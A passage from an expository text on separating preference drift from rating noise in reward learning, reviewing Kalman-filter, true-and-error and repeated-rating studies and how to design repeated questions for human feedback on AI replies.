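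Chen, Heckman and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning*, found a curve of such pairs for a simulated particle whose position a sensor measures at regular intervals. When they changed the interval, only the true pair still gave correct error bars. The same happens in the running example. If the person gives a rating only every 25 weeks, the learner with Q = 0.032 and R = 0.64 calculates an error variance of 0.42, but the actual figure is 0.52. Chen and colleagues could check the error bars directly because their simulation supplied the particle's true position, but a developer has no record of a person's true preference.

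### A learner that estimates both kinds of noise

A learner can estimate Q and R as the answers arrive instead of relying on guesses. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, built such a learner to explain how people and animals learn about rewards. They call process noise volatility and measurement noise stochasticity. Like Shephard's inflation model, theirs runs many Kalman filters in parallel, in this case about a hundred, and gives more weight to those that predict new outcomes well.

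Both kinds of noise make outcomes more variable, so they are hard to tell apart. But more drift makes neighbouring outcomes more alike, because drift carries over from one outcome to the next, while larger measurement errors make them less alike, because each error is independent of the others.

Piray and Daw simulated four environments, combining a process-noise variance of 0.5 or 1.5 with a measurement-noise variance of 1 or 3. The full model learned to distinguish them, and its gain correctly rose with process noise and fell with measurement noise.

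They then removed the model's ability to track one kind of noise. When the model could not track measurement noise, it treated all the extra variability as drift, so its gain rose as measurement noise increased. When it could not track process noise, it treated real changes as measurement noise, and its gain fell when drift became faster. In both cases, the gain moved in the wrong direction rather than staying the same.

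Piray and Daw use this reversal to explain an older experiment with rats. A sudden change in what a light and a tone predicted made healthy rats learn faster but made rats with amygdala damage learn more slowly. The model reproduces both results if the damage keeps the estimate of process noise small and constant. They acknowledge that many of the individual results they discuss could have other explanations.

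The simulations apply more directly to a reward learner, because the statistical problem is the same. Suppose a developer sets Q close to zero and lets the system re-estimate R from the scatter of recent ratings. If the person's preference starts changing quickly, the ratings scatter more, the estimate of R rises and the gain falls, so the learner responds less to new ratings just when it should respond more. Fixing R at a low value and estimating only Q creates the opposite problem, because a few weeks of careless ratings would look like rapid drift.

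### Can people tell the two apart?

Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, tested whether people can tell the two kinds of noise apart. Participants moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a bird they couldn't see. The bird's random movement was the process noise, and the wind that blew the bags off course was the measurement noise. The instructions described both but didn't say how large they were. Each participant played four blocks of 50 drops, one for each combination of process-noise variance (4 or 49) and measurement-noise variance (16 or 64).

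The task measures a person's gain directly, as the distance they moved the bucket divided by the distance by which the last bag had missed it. In the first experiment, with 223 people, the average gain rose with process noise (t = 5.6) and fell with measurement noise (t = −6.4). The second experiment, with 420 people, found the same pattern (t = 4.2 and −9.7). A t-value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to arise by chance. People also raised their gain after two misses in the same direction and lowered it after misses in opposite directions, which suggests that they used how consecutive outcomes were related.

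Participants varied widely. In the first experiment, almost 30 per cent raised their gain when measurement noise increased, and 35 per cent lowered it when process noise increased. Gains were also generally higher than ideal, especially when the bird moved little.

Fifty drops give only a rough estimate of one person's gain, so some of these apparent reversals are probably due to chance. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, repeated the bird task with 2,532 people and found the same average effects (t = 10.7 and −22.1). They also classified each person, using stricter thresholds taken from earlier data. About 14 per cent of people clearly treated measurement noise as change, 12 per cent treated change as noise, and 21 per cent adjusted to both correctly. The remaining half or so fitted none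 of these groups.

Pulcu and Browning reached a less favourable conclusion in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (eLife, 2025). Their 70 participants repeatedly chose between two shapes, each of which brought a win and a loss of up to £1. They completed six blocks of 60 choices, the first for practice. In some blocks the average amounts stayed constant, and in others they jumped every 9 to 15 choices. The random variation around the average had a standard deviation of either 5 or 35 pence. Frequent jumps and large random variation produced a similar range of amounts, so participants could tell them apart only by the order of the outcomes.

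Learning rates, the psychologists' term for gains, rose when the averages jumped (F = 22.2, p < 0.001), but random variation had no significant overall effect on them (F = 0.63, p = 0.43). When the averages were constant, more random variation raised the learning rate (p = 0.03), as if people had mistaken noise for change.

To explain this, Pulcu and Browning built a model that estimates both kinds of noise, then made its estimates coarser until its choices resembled each participant's. The best match usually needed a coarser estimate of random variation than of change, and the resulting model often labelled noisy periods as periods of change. Because the coarseness was fitted to the participants' choices, some of the agreement was built in. Pupil measurements from 36 participants provide more independent support. As Pulcu and Browning had predicted, pupils were larger when the coarse model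 estimated more change or less random variation. Pupil size did not follow this pattern across the task's actual blocks.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies agree that people learn faster when the world changes faster, and that some people mistake noise for change. A substantial minority did so in the bird task, and in the model that best fitted that task's data, the estimate of process noise rose somewhat when only measurement noise had increased. The studies disagree about whether the average person learns more slowly when outcomes are noisier.

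Piray and Daw, commenting on an earlier version of the other study, point to its smaller sample and its binary outcomes. A sample of 70 could miss a modest effect, but that alone would not explain why noise raised learning rates when the averages were constant. The binary-outcome explanation is weaker, because in the published study the choices were binary but the outcomes were amounts of money. Fang and Piray also gave 723 people two tasks with binary outcomes and a hidden state that jumped, and again found lower gains with more measurement noise. They had to infer those gains by fitting a model that already separates the two kinds of noise, so this evidence is less direct than the bucket movements.

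The instructions may matter more. Participants in the bird task and the binary tasks learned in advance that there were two independent sources of noise. Pulcu and Browning told their participants that the better option could change, but not that random variation would differ between blocks. Someone who expects change and has heard nothing about noise could reasonably treat a surprising outcome as change. On this reading, most people can tell change from random variation when they know that both exist, but do so less reliably when they have to discover this themselves.

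### From learning about outcomes to learning about preferences

In all these experiments, a person was learning about something outside themselves, and the researchers had chosen Q and R, so the results don't measure how fast preferences drift or how noisy ratings are. They show that a learner can separate the two kinds of noise from a sequence of observations alone, at least when both are fairly large, and that leaving one out causes predictable mistakes.

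These experiments may also be relevant to raters. A person's opinion of a chatbot depends partly on how well its recent answers turned out. If the person gives one bad answer too much weight, their opinion really changes, even though the chatbot has not. A reward learner would be right to record this as drift, but the new opinion could be less well founded than the old one. None of the experiments tested this, because none asked people to rate something repeatedly.

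Slow drift is also much harder to detect than the drift in the bird task, where Q/R ranged from 0.06 to 3. An unusually high rating makes one week's change positive and the next week's negative, so successive changes are negatively correlated. Drift weakens this correlation, which ranged from about −0.48 to −0.20 in the bird task. In the running example, where Q/R is 0.01, the correlation is −0.498, compared with −0.5 if there were no drift. No realistic number of weekly ratings could distinguish these two values, so evidence of slow drift has to come from answers given further apart.

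## Asking the same question again at short and long intervals

Asking the same question again at short and long intervals separates preference drift from rating error, because drift accumulates over time and rating error does not. Two ratings given ten minutes apart differ because each contains some error. Two ratings given a year apart contain the same kind of error, but they can also differ because the preference has changed.

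In the local-level model, the later rating minus the earlier one equals the weekly changes in between, plus the later error, minus the earlier error. These are all independent with mean zero, so their variances add. For two ratings h weeks apart,

expected squared difference = 2R + hQ.

The expected squared difference increases linearly with the gap h, starting at 2R with slope Q. In the running example, it is 2.01 after one week, 2.22 after 22 weeks, 2.52 after a year and 3.00 after 100 weeks. A developer who measured only the one-week and 100-week values would divide their difference, 0.99, by 99 weeks to get Q = 0.01. Subtracting Q from 2.01 and halving the result gives R = 1.

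The line would look the same if the preference had a 1 per cent chance each week of jumping a full point up or down and otherwise stayed the same. The gap test measures how much a preference changes on average, but not whether it changes gradually or in jumps.

The formula also assumes that each rating has its own independent error. A bad mood breaks this assumption because it lowers all the ratings a person gives that day, then passes by the following week. Suppose such day-long effects have a variance of 0.1, on top of R = 1. Two ratings on the same day have an expected squared difference of 2.00, since they share the mood. The expected squared difference is 2.21 for ratings a week apart and 3.20 for ratings 100 weeks apart. Comparing only the same-day and one-week figures would give a Q of 0.21, which is 21 times too high, while comparing the one-week and 100-week figures gives the correct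 0.01. A sound design therefore repeats questions at three or more intervals, including within a session, from one session to the next, and over a much longer period. A learner that receives one rating a week should treat the mood as measurement noise and set R to 1.1.

### Asking twice in one session

Two choices between the same pair of replies either match or don't, so there is no difference to square. The equivalent of the gap test for choices is the true-and-error model, which psychologists developed to study choices between gambles. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) applies it to one person who answers each question twice per session over several sessions. The model assumes that the person truly prefers either A or B at any moment, and that each answer has a chance e, below one half, of being wrong. It also assumes that true preferences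 stay the same during a session but may change between sessions.

Two answers in one session differ only if exactly one of them is an error, which has probability

r = 2e(1 − e).

With an error rate of e = 0.1, the person reverses 18 per cent of answers within a session. A developer can calculate the error rate from the proportion of answers reversed, r, using e = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.

Now compare answers from two different sessions. If the true preference is the same in both, the answers still differ 18 per cent of the time. If it has switched, they differ when both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens 82 per cent of the time. Write s for the share of true preferences that switched and b for the share of answers that differ between sessions. Then b = r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s, so

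s = (b − r) / (1 − 2r).

If answers differ 30 per cent of the time between sessions, s is 0.12/0.64, or about 19 per cent. The rise in reversals is only 12 percentage points because errors hide some of the switches.

Repeating questions can also change how a developer interprets a person's answers. Birnbaum and Bahra invent two people, Jane and Joe, who each answer two questions per session for 20 sessions. In every question, one gamble is objectively better because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given prize. Jane picks the worse gamble in 13 of her 40 answers and Joe in 12 of his. Jane contradicts herself in 9 sessions, picking the better gamble in one question and the worse in the other, which implies an error rate of 0.34. At that rate, someone who always preferred the better gamble would pick the worse one in both questions by accident in about 2.3 of the 20 sessions,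 and Jane does so in 2. Joe contradicts himself in only 4 sessions, which implies an error rate of 0.11. At his rate, accidents would explain only 0.25 sessions with two worse picks, but he has 4. The model estimates that Joe truly preferred the worse gamble 24 per cent of the time and that Jane never did.

Under the model, errors should produce reversals in both directions equally often. A third invented person, Jake, has 14 reversals in one direction and 2 in the other, so his data contradict the model. The actual study had 102 students, who came for two visits a week apart, and the model fitted 7 of them poorly. The median error rate was 0.17, which implies reversals 28 per cent of the time within a session. Some of these reversals may come from the design, since the two questions were similar rather than identical.

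Schramm (2020), in *The individual true and error model*, points out that the model doesn't measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. If the difference in reward between two replies grows from 1 to 3, the preference becomes much stronger, and the Bradley-Terry chance of picking the less preferred reply falls from 27 to 5 per cent. The true-and-error model would record this as a lower error rate and no switch. Its estimate of s counts only changes in which reply the person prefers, so a developer can't use it directly as a value of Q.

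### Preferences that drift from session to session

The basic model ignores the order of the sessions. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, add a rule that the probability of each set of true preferences in the next session depends only on the current set. In the gradual versions of their model, a person usually keeps the same preferences and sometimes moves to a similar set. For example, a person who starts giving slightly more weight to the chance of winning might reverse only one of three choices.

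For a single question, the simplest version has the person switching sides with a fixed chance a between one session and the next. The chance that the true preferences in two sessions h apart differ is then

s(h) = (1 − (1 − 2a)^h) / 2.

With weekly sessions, a = 0.02 and e = 0.1, answers differ 19 per cent of the time after one week, 29 per cent after ten weeks and 46 per cent after a year. This rate levels off at 50 per cent, while the squared difference between ratings keeps growing. If the gap is so long that half the answers differ, the developer learns that preferences changed but learns little about how fast.

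Birnbaum and Wan also consider a person who picks a new set of preferences at random for each session. That person reverses more answers between sessions than within them, but no more when the sessions are far apart than when they are close together, as with the daily moods. In simulations of 20 sessions, reversals rose significantly with the gap for 39 of 100 people with gradual drift. Among 100 people who picked new preferences each time, 5 had a significant correlation in either direction, the rate expected by chance. The test therefore separates the two cases, but 20 sessions with six answers each are too few to detect drift in most individuals.

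Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, ran a longer experiment in which students chose between gambles with three equally likely prizes. Each of 30 sessions contained 12 problems, shown twice with the gambles in reversed positions, and two check questions with an obviously better option. Birnbaum excluded two students whose repeated answers matched only about half the time, as they would if chosen at random. The remaining 22 reversed 13.5 per cent of their answers within sessions and 18.1 per cent between sessions. If they all had the same error rate, it would be about 7 per cent, and about 6 per cent of true preferences would have differed between an average pair of sessions.

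Reversals became more common as the gap between repetitions grew for 21 of the 22 students, and the trend was significant for 15. Birnbaum counts 14 students whose answers showed evidence that their true preferences changed. Only 4 students gave answers compatible with one fixed set of preferences throughout.

One student gave 7 to 11 matching pairs of answers out of 12 in each of the first 21 sessions. In session 22 the student switched to a different pattern of choices on every problem, then made no reversals in the last eight sessions. Most of the change came in this one jump, but the correlation between reversals and the gap between sessions was still 0.96, one of the highest in the study, because sessions further apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides of a jump.

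But the students finished all 30 sessions within two hours. Some were probably settling on a way to handle an unfamiliar task, so the experiment is weak evidence about drift over months. A new rater might go through the same adjustment in their first afternoon, and a developer could leave that period out when estimating long-run drift.

Birnbaum and Wan describe a more striking case from an earlier experiment that continued a week later. By the end of the first day, one participant's 60 choices fitted a consistent set of rankings. The person began the second week with similar answers, but by the eighth session that week all 60 had reversed, which independent errors would be very unlikely to produce.

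### The dispute over independence

Many analyses of repeated choices assume that each answer to a question is an independent draw with a fixed probability. Standard reward models make this assumption when they give the same comparison the same odds in January and June. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober relied on it in 2011 to test whether preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Their 18 participants each made 800 choices in one sitting and saw each main pair of gambles 20 times. The researchers turned each set of 20 answers into a proportion and concluded that the proportions were compatible with transitive preferences.

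Birnbaum objected that proportions can hide a change of mind. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A for eight sessions, then reverses all three preferences for the next twelve. The resulting proportions, 40 and 60 per cent, satisfy one standard test of transitivity, although the person's preferences were circular in every session. He also reanalysed part of the 2011 data and found that 17 of the 18 participants reversed their choices more often when the gap between repetitions was longer. The increase was statistically significant for 9 of them.

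Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, defended the assumption in *Reply*. They counted how often a person's answer changed from one presentation of a pair to the next. If the answers are independent and the chance of choosing A is θ, the expected number of changes in 20 answers is 38θ(1 − θ). Only about 3 per cent of 540 such tests rejected independence, no more than chance would produce. Cha and colleagues also argued that Birnbaum's tests had unknown false-alarm rates, had been run on a third of the data and gave different results when run on the rest. They argued too that the true-and-error model itself assumes independent answers, and that allowing preferences to change would make it untestable.

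In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, Birnbaum (2013) replied to this last argument with an example. Suppose a person truly prefers B in 63 per cent of sessions and has an error rate of 11 per cent. Each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being B, so two independent answers would both be B 36 per cent of the time. The model predicts 50 per cent because both answers in a session reflect the same true preference, even though their errors are independent. The model remains testable because it requires equal numbers of reversals in the two directions. Birnbaum also reported violations of independence in the data he had previously left out. He later noted that a result at the 5 per cent level by his method came out at 4.7 per cent by his critics' method, so his was slightly less prone to false alarms.

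The 3 per cent rejection rate is weak evidence that answers are independent, because each test used only 20 answers. Suppose a person with an error rate of 20 per cent switches from A to B halfway through. The expected number of changes is 6.4, compared with 9.5 for independent answers. That difference is 1.4 standard errors, and the test needs about 2 to reject independence, so it would usually miss even a complete change of mind. Birnbaum's tests combine all of a person's questions and can detect weaker patterns. His 2021 experiment, which added the repeats within sessions that the 2011 study lacked, also supports his view that answers are not independent over time. The experiment does not establish whether the 2011 conclusion about transitivity was wrong. Cha and colleagues argue that the theory they tested allows choice probabilities to change, and that only their statistical test requires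 them to stay constant.

### Designing the repeats

A developer should randomly choose which questions to repeat before seeing the first answers. Surprising answers are more likely to be errors, so repeating the questions that produced them would make the second answers differ unusually often, even if preferences had not changed. The replies being judged must also stay word for word the same. If a newer model rewrites them, a changed answer may reflect the new wording rather than a changed preference.

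The main problem with short gaps is that people may remember their first answer. Suppose preferences never change and e = 0.1, but people copy their first answer from memory in 30 per cent of the repeats within a session. Reversals within sessions fall from 18 to 12.6 per cent, while those between sessions stay at 18 per cent. The formula then gives a switching rate of 7 per cent, when the true rate is zero. Filler questions between repeats make recall harder. Regenwetter and his co-authors kept repeats of a pair at least 24 trials apart, and Birnbaum and Bahra used at least 107 fillers in their second study. A distinctive chatbot reply is probably easier to recognise than a pair of gambles, so developers may need more fillers, or a gap of several hours.

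Swapping the order of the two replies when a question is repeated exposes people who answer by position. Someone who always picks the reply on the left agrees with themselves every time if the order stays the same, and never if it is swapped. The developer should swap the order in the same share of repeats at every time gap. Otherwise a habit of favouring the left would change the reversal rate at one gap but not another, which would look like drift or hide real drift.

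Noise can also change over time. A person might have an error rate of 10 per cent in January and 20 per cent in June, when tired of the task. Even if their preferences stayed the same, their answers in the two months would differ 26 per cent of the time. A developer who measured noise only in January would conclude that 12.5 per cent of preferences had switched. Asking some questions twice within each month prevents this mistake, because the repeated answers in June would differ 32 per cent of the time, which shows that noise had risen.

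Developers can include fixed reference items in every session to detect changes that affect every answer. These are questions whose answers should not depend on taste, such as a comparison between a correct sum and an incorrect one. If ratings of the reference items fall along with the other ratings, the person has probably become a harsher grader. If only the other ratings move, a change in preference is more likely.

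Reference items are less reliable as a test of attention. In Birnbaum's 2021 experiment, five students picked the obviously worse option in more than half of the check questions. Two of them did so every time, yet gave the same answer on 99 per cent of the repeated problems. Their rule seems to have been to always take the gamble with the narrower range of prizes. A developer who removed everyone who failed the check questions would have excluded two of the most consistent participants.

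The long gap should match how long the learner is meant to keep using old feedback. Developers can rarely wait years, as economists do with their panels, and slow drift is hard to see over a few months. Birnbaum and Wan treat it as an open question whether drift depends on calendar time or on how many questions a person has answered, and they suggest fitting the model with different measures of time. Varying the number of questions people answer between two dates would help distinguish these possibilities.

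### How many repeats are enough

A rough calculation shows how much data the test needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two reversal rates, r at the short gap and b at the long one, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of pairs of answers required at each gap is about

n = 7.84 × [r(1 − r) + b(1 − b)] / (b − r)².

The table applies this with e = 0.1, so that r = 18 per cent.

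| True preferences switched | Reversals at the long gap | Pairs needed at each gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2,400 |
| 10% | 24% | 640 |
| 19% | 30% | 195 |

Halving the share of switches roughly quadruples the data required. Noise also increases the data required. With the median error rate of 0.17 from Birnbaum and Bahra's study, detecting 19 per cent switching takes about 510 pairs at each gap instead of 195.

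For ratings, the same approach compares average squared differences. In the running example, distinguishing a one-week gap from a 22-week gap takes about 3,200 pairs of ratings at each gap. If the longer gap is a year, the number falls to about 630, and if it is 100 weeks, to about 210. Waiting longer therefore helps far more than asking more often. If Q were 0.25, a few dozen pairs would be enough at 22 weeks.

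Asking each question twice in every session and averaging the answers also helps, as long as people don't remember their answers and moods don't last all day. For the 100-week comparison, this reduces the data needed from 210 pairs of ratings to about 80 pairs of averages. Each pair of averages uses four ratings, so the total number of ratings falls by about a quarter.

The developer would collect the first answer in each pair anyway as ordinary feedback, so only the second answer is extra work. Detecting 19 per cent switching takes about 390 extra answers across the two gaps. That is about half an hour of work at the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed to compare short video clips, or six and a half hours at a minute each for chatbot replies. The repeats are also useful as training data, although a second answer to an old question usually gives the learner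 less information than a first answer to a new one.

Repeating questions is a small burden when spread over many people. Suppose 50 people each answer 20 questions a week for a year, and 5 per cent of the questions are repeats. That gives 2,600 repeats, enough to detect switching in about 7 per cent of preferences if half the repeats come after the short interval and half after the long one. A real study would need somewhat more, because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. The result is also an average for the group, so a few people who switch often could account for it.

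The same 5 per cent gives only 52 repeats a year from each person, far too few to estimate an individual's drift. Reaching 390 repeats a year would take more than a third of the person's answers. For a thorough test of one person, Birnbaum and Wan propose an even heavier load of an hour a week for 20 weeks, with ten sessions in each hour and every question asked twice per session.

Pooling data across people can reduce that burden without treating everyone as identical. Schramm simulated people who each answered three questions twice per session, then estimated how often each person held each set of true preferences. A hierarchical model, which pulls each person's estimates towards the group's, had a mean squared error of 0.0100 with 60 people and 12 sessions each. Fitting each person separately gave a slightly higher error, 0.0113, even with twice as many sessions. However, the simulated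 people varied around common averages, which favours pooling. Pooling would help less with raters whose preferences have little in common.

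## How consistent people are when they rate AI outputs twice

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in most datasets of feedback on AI, nobody rates the same output twice. Evidence about measurement noise therefore comes mainly from accidental duplicates and small side checks. One source of duplicates is PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated their replies (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Up to four models answered a person's opening message, and the person rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. In later turns the person rated two replies at a time, both from the model they had scored highest at the start.

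Sometimes two models, usually closely related ones such as two versions of Claude, gave exactly the same reply. Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had rated such duplicates. The two scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. In another 40 cases, at least two people had rated the same reply to the same message, and the gap between their highest and lowest scores averaged 35.4 points. Only the 5.8 is relevant to R, because the 35.4 measures disagreement between people. A developer who mistook the larger figure for one person's noise would overstate R more than tenfold.

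If nothing has changed between repeats, R is half the average squared difference between them. The 44 differences have a standard deviation of 9.3, so R is about 60 and the typical error is just under 8 points. But the median difference is 1 point, while Gaussian errors of that size would produce a median of about 7. Most duplicates received almost identical scores, and a few received very different ones. A Kalman filter with R = 60 would therefore give too little weight to the many careful ratings and too much to the occasional slip.

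The duplicates usually appeared on the same screen, which rules out drift. Raters could also see that the duplicates matched, so ordinary feedback is probably noisier.

### Similar pairs and a 15-point threshold

In an ICML 2026 position paper, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM more widely and added a second dataset, PluriHarms. For PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-duplicates. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts. They kept pairs rated by the same person with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points,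 a threshold they chose because it is roughly one standard deviation of the score differences in both datasets.

By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent. The paper also reports that the median rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of pairs in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms, and that the average gap in PRISM was 23.7 points. The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If 80 per cent of the pairs were less than 15 points apart, the rest would have to average nearly 60 points to give a mean of 23.7. The mean and the 56 per cent look more like results from a wider search in the paper's appendix, where 55 per cent of 43,933 similar pairs were inconsistent.

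None of these percentages measures how often people change their answer to the same question. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, and different replies may deserve different scores. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request more harmful than the other.

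The remaining three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, so they come closer to a repeat. People scored them within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. Gaps of more than 30 points were rare for two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied (5 per cent), but more common for two questions about reverse-engineering software (22 per cent) and two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems (24 per cent). The average score for the reactor requests also fell from 80 with one wording to 65 with the other. Independent errors would not produce this shift, so many raters evidently reacted to the wording in the same way.

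### Four types of response

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to those with the same prompt, reply and model. This left 44 pairs, a different set from the 44 that Kirk and colleagues had found. The two scores in each pair were 15 to 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these pairs into four types.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Pairs | Mean gap |
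|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task asks for a number | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | 33.1 |
| Measurement artefact | A misread reply or a misused scale | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, in this case one that is still unsettled | 1 | 22.0 |

One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, and it is hard to think of a preference that would explain all three scores. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which impression came first. One of the artefacts was a reply that only repeated the user's message, which scored 47 and 1. In the only case of a genuine but unsettled preference, a user gave 63 and 85 to a reply that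 agreed with their political statement.

The types call for different remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues would drop or downweight non-attitudes, ask more specific questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the interface or instructions when a rating is an artefact. Only genuine preferences should go into training unchanged. A noise model with one error variance would treat all four types alike.

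Ghafouri and colleagues used their own judgement to sort the pairs. They coded each pair for the kind of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, the number of competing criteria and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. They classified all 18 pairs about greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 about opinions, values or creative tasks. The researchers see this as support for the scheme, but they classified the pairs partly by content, so the method itself produces some of the match.

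Some of the non-attitudes may also be artefacts of how the ratings were collected. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions. But the opening replies in PRISM came from different models, so two identical replies from one model must have come either from separate conversations or from a later turn, where both were on screen together. Several of the published examples, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", are clearly replies to an earlier answer, which points to a later turn. In four of the nine published examples, one score is exactly 50, the middle of the scale, which would happen if both sliders started there and the rater moved only one.

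We also can't estimate the rate of drift from the 44 pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent and acknowledge that this rules out estimating how common each type is among all ratings. The one pair classed as a genuine preference reflects a view that hasn't settled, and the scheme has no category for a settled view that later changed, so the result doesn't mean that 2 per cent of changed answers reflect a change of mind.

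### What removing inconsistent raters changes

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens when a developer leaves out the least consistent raters. PluriHarms has no repeated ratings, so they measured consistency differently. They sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy, calculated the variance of each person's scores within a theme, and divided it by the variance in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the person gave similar scores to requests on the same theme.

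The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. To test whether this affects decisions, the researchers simulated panels of five raters, counting a score above 50 as a vote that the request was harmful. They report that leaving out the less consistent raters reverses the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of requests. The appendix lists 17 such reversals, which would be 11 per cent of the 150 requests, and a further 11 when only the less consistent raters vote. Together these make 28, or 18.7 per cent, which is close to the published figure.

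Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be lenient, rather than being spread evenly around the average. But Li and colleagues chose requests that ranged from benign to plainly harmful, so a single theme can include both mild and severe requests. A rater who distinguishes between them will have a high ratio, while one who considers everything about self-harm dangerous will have a low ratio and a high average. Removing the "inconsistent" half could therefore remove the most discerning raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

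### Planned repeats, minutes and days apart

Two studies from late 2026 repeated questions on purpose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same reply in 51 pairs (68 per cent). Agreement was 74 per cent (34 of 46) when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59 per cent (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

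The sample is small, so the 95 per cent interval for overall agreement runs from about 57 to 79 per cent, and it would be wider if it accounted for the answers coming from only ten people. The gap in agreement between strong and slight preferences is 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless restricted their model tests to strong preferences. This gives cleaner data but removes the close pairs, where a small change in preference would be most likely to alter a choice.

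People were much more consistent in the other study, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight people rated how similar the two AI replies in a pair were, from 1 to 5. Each person saw three pairs again after at least 12 other items, with the two replies swapped. They repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and their scores never changed by more than one point. Different people agreed with each other far less, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.61 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

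The results of the two studies differ partly because raters can check similarity against the text, while choosing the better reply requires weighing qualities such as accuracy and tone against each other. Raters also repeated the similarity ratings within the same session, so they may have remembered their first scores.

Measured consistency also depends on the scale. A five-point scale hides small errors because people round their answers, but any error that does show is at least one step, which is a quarter of the scale, or 25 points out of 100. Under the 15-point rule, between 21 and 33 per cent of the repeats in the similarity study would count as inconsistent, much like the rates in PRISM and PluriHarms. The typical error for overall similarity is 0.4 points, or a tenth of the scale's length, which is slightly more than for the PRISM duplicates. When people choose between two replies,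 even a tiny error can reverse the choice if the replies are nearly equal.

Comparisons can stay the same even when a person's use of the scale shifts. If someone marks everything five points lower the second time, every score changes but the ranking doesn't. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored the contributions in 50 research papers twice, section by section, and their rankings were more consistent than their exact scores. An AI model also scored the papers twice and was more consistent than the people. It wasn't necessarily more accurate, because it may have made the same mistake both times. Repeated ratings by people or models reveal only the errors that vary from one rating to the next.

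### Why a single interval is not enough

If nobody's preferences changed during the three days of the memory study, 68 per cent agreement implies an error rate of 20 per cent, since two ratings would then disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the time. This error rate is probably a little high, because people could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counts as a mismatch without being a full reversal. The assumption that no preferences changed is a larger problem, because other combinations of error and preference change would also produce 68 per cent agreement.

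| Error rate | Preferences that switched in three days | Mismatches if asked twice in one session |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 32% |
| 10% | 22% | 18% |
| 5% | 28% | 9.5% |
| 0% | 32% | 0% |

It seems unlikely that a fifth of a person's lasting preferences would change in three days, but this judgement comes from background knowledge, not from the study's measurements. Asking some questions twice in one session would distinguish the rows. About 150 pairs of answers at each interval would give an 80 per cent chance of telling the first row from the second. Combining this study with the PRISM duplicates can't replace that test, because the tasks and scales differ.

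Keswani and colleagues had people make choices about allocating kidneys over several sessions. Models fitted to the same person's choices in different sessions differed more when the sessions were further apart. Drift in that person's preferences would produce this pattern, but the study didn't test how people judge AI replies.

Even if preferences stay the same, an average error rate of 20 per cent can describe very different people. One person might have a preference about every pair but choose the wrong option one time in five. Another might always answer correctly on the 36 per cent of pairs where they have a firm preference, and answer at random on the other 64 per cent. Both would agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time. Asking each question three times would not distinguish them, because all three answers would match in 52 per cent of cases for both. With four answers to each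 question, the first person's answers would split two and two 15 per cent of the time, and the second person's 24 per cent. A developer who wants to detect answers given without a settled preference therefore needs more than one repeat per question, and in this example needs three.

### Noise that varies with the item and the rater

The running example gives every rating the same error variance, R = 1. The evidence on AI feedback suggests that R should vary, first of all with the item being rated. People were more consistent about Goldman Sachs than about reactor safety, and probably more so about strong preferences than slight ones. Keswani and colleagues also found that answers were less stable when people took longer to decide and when they weighed more features of the patients.

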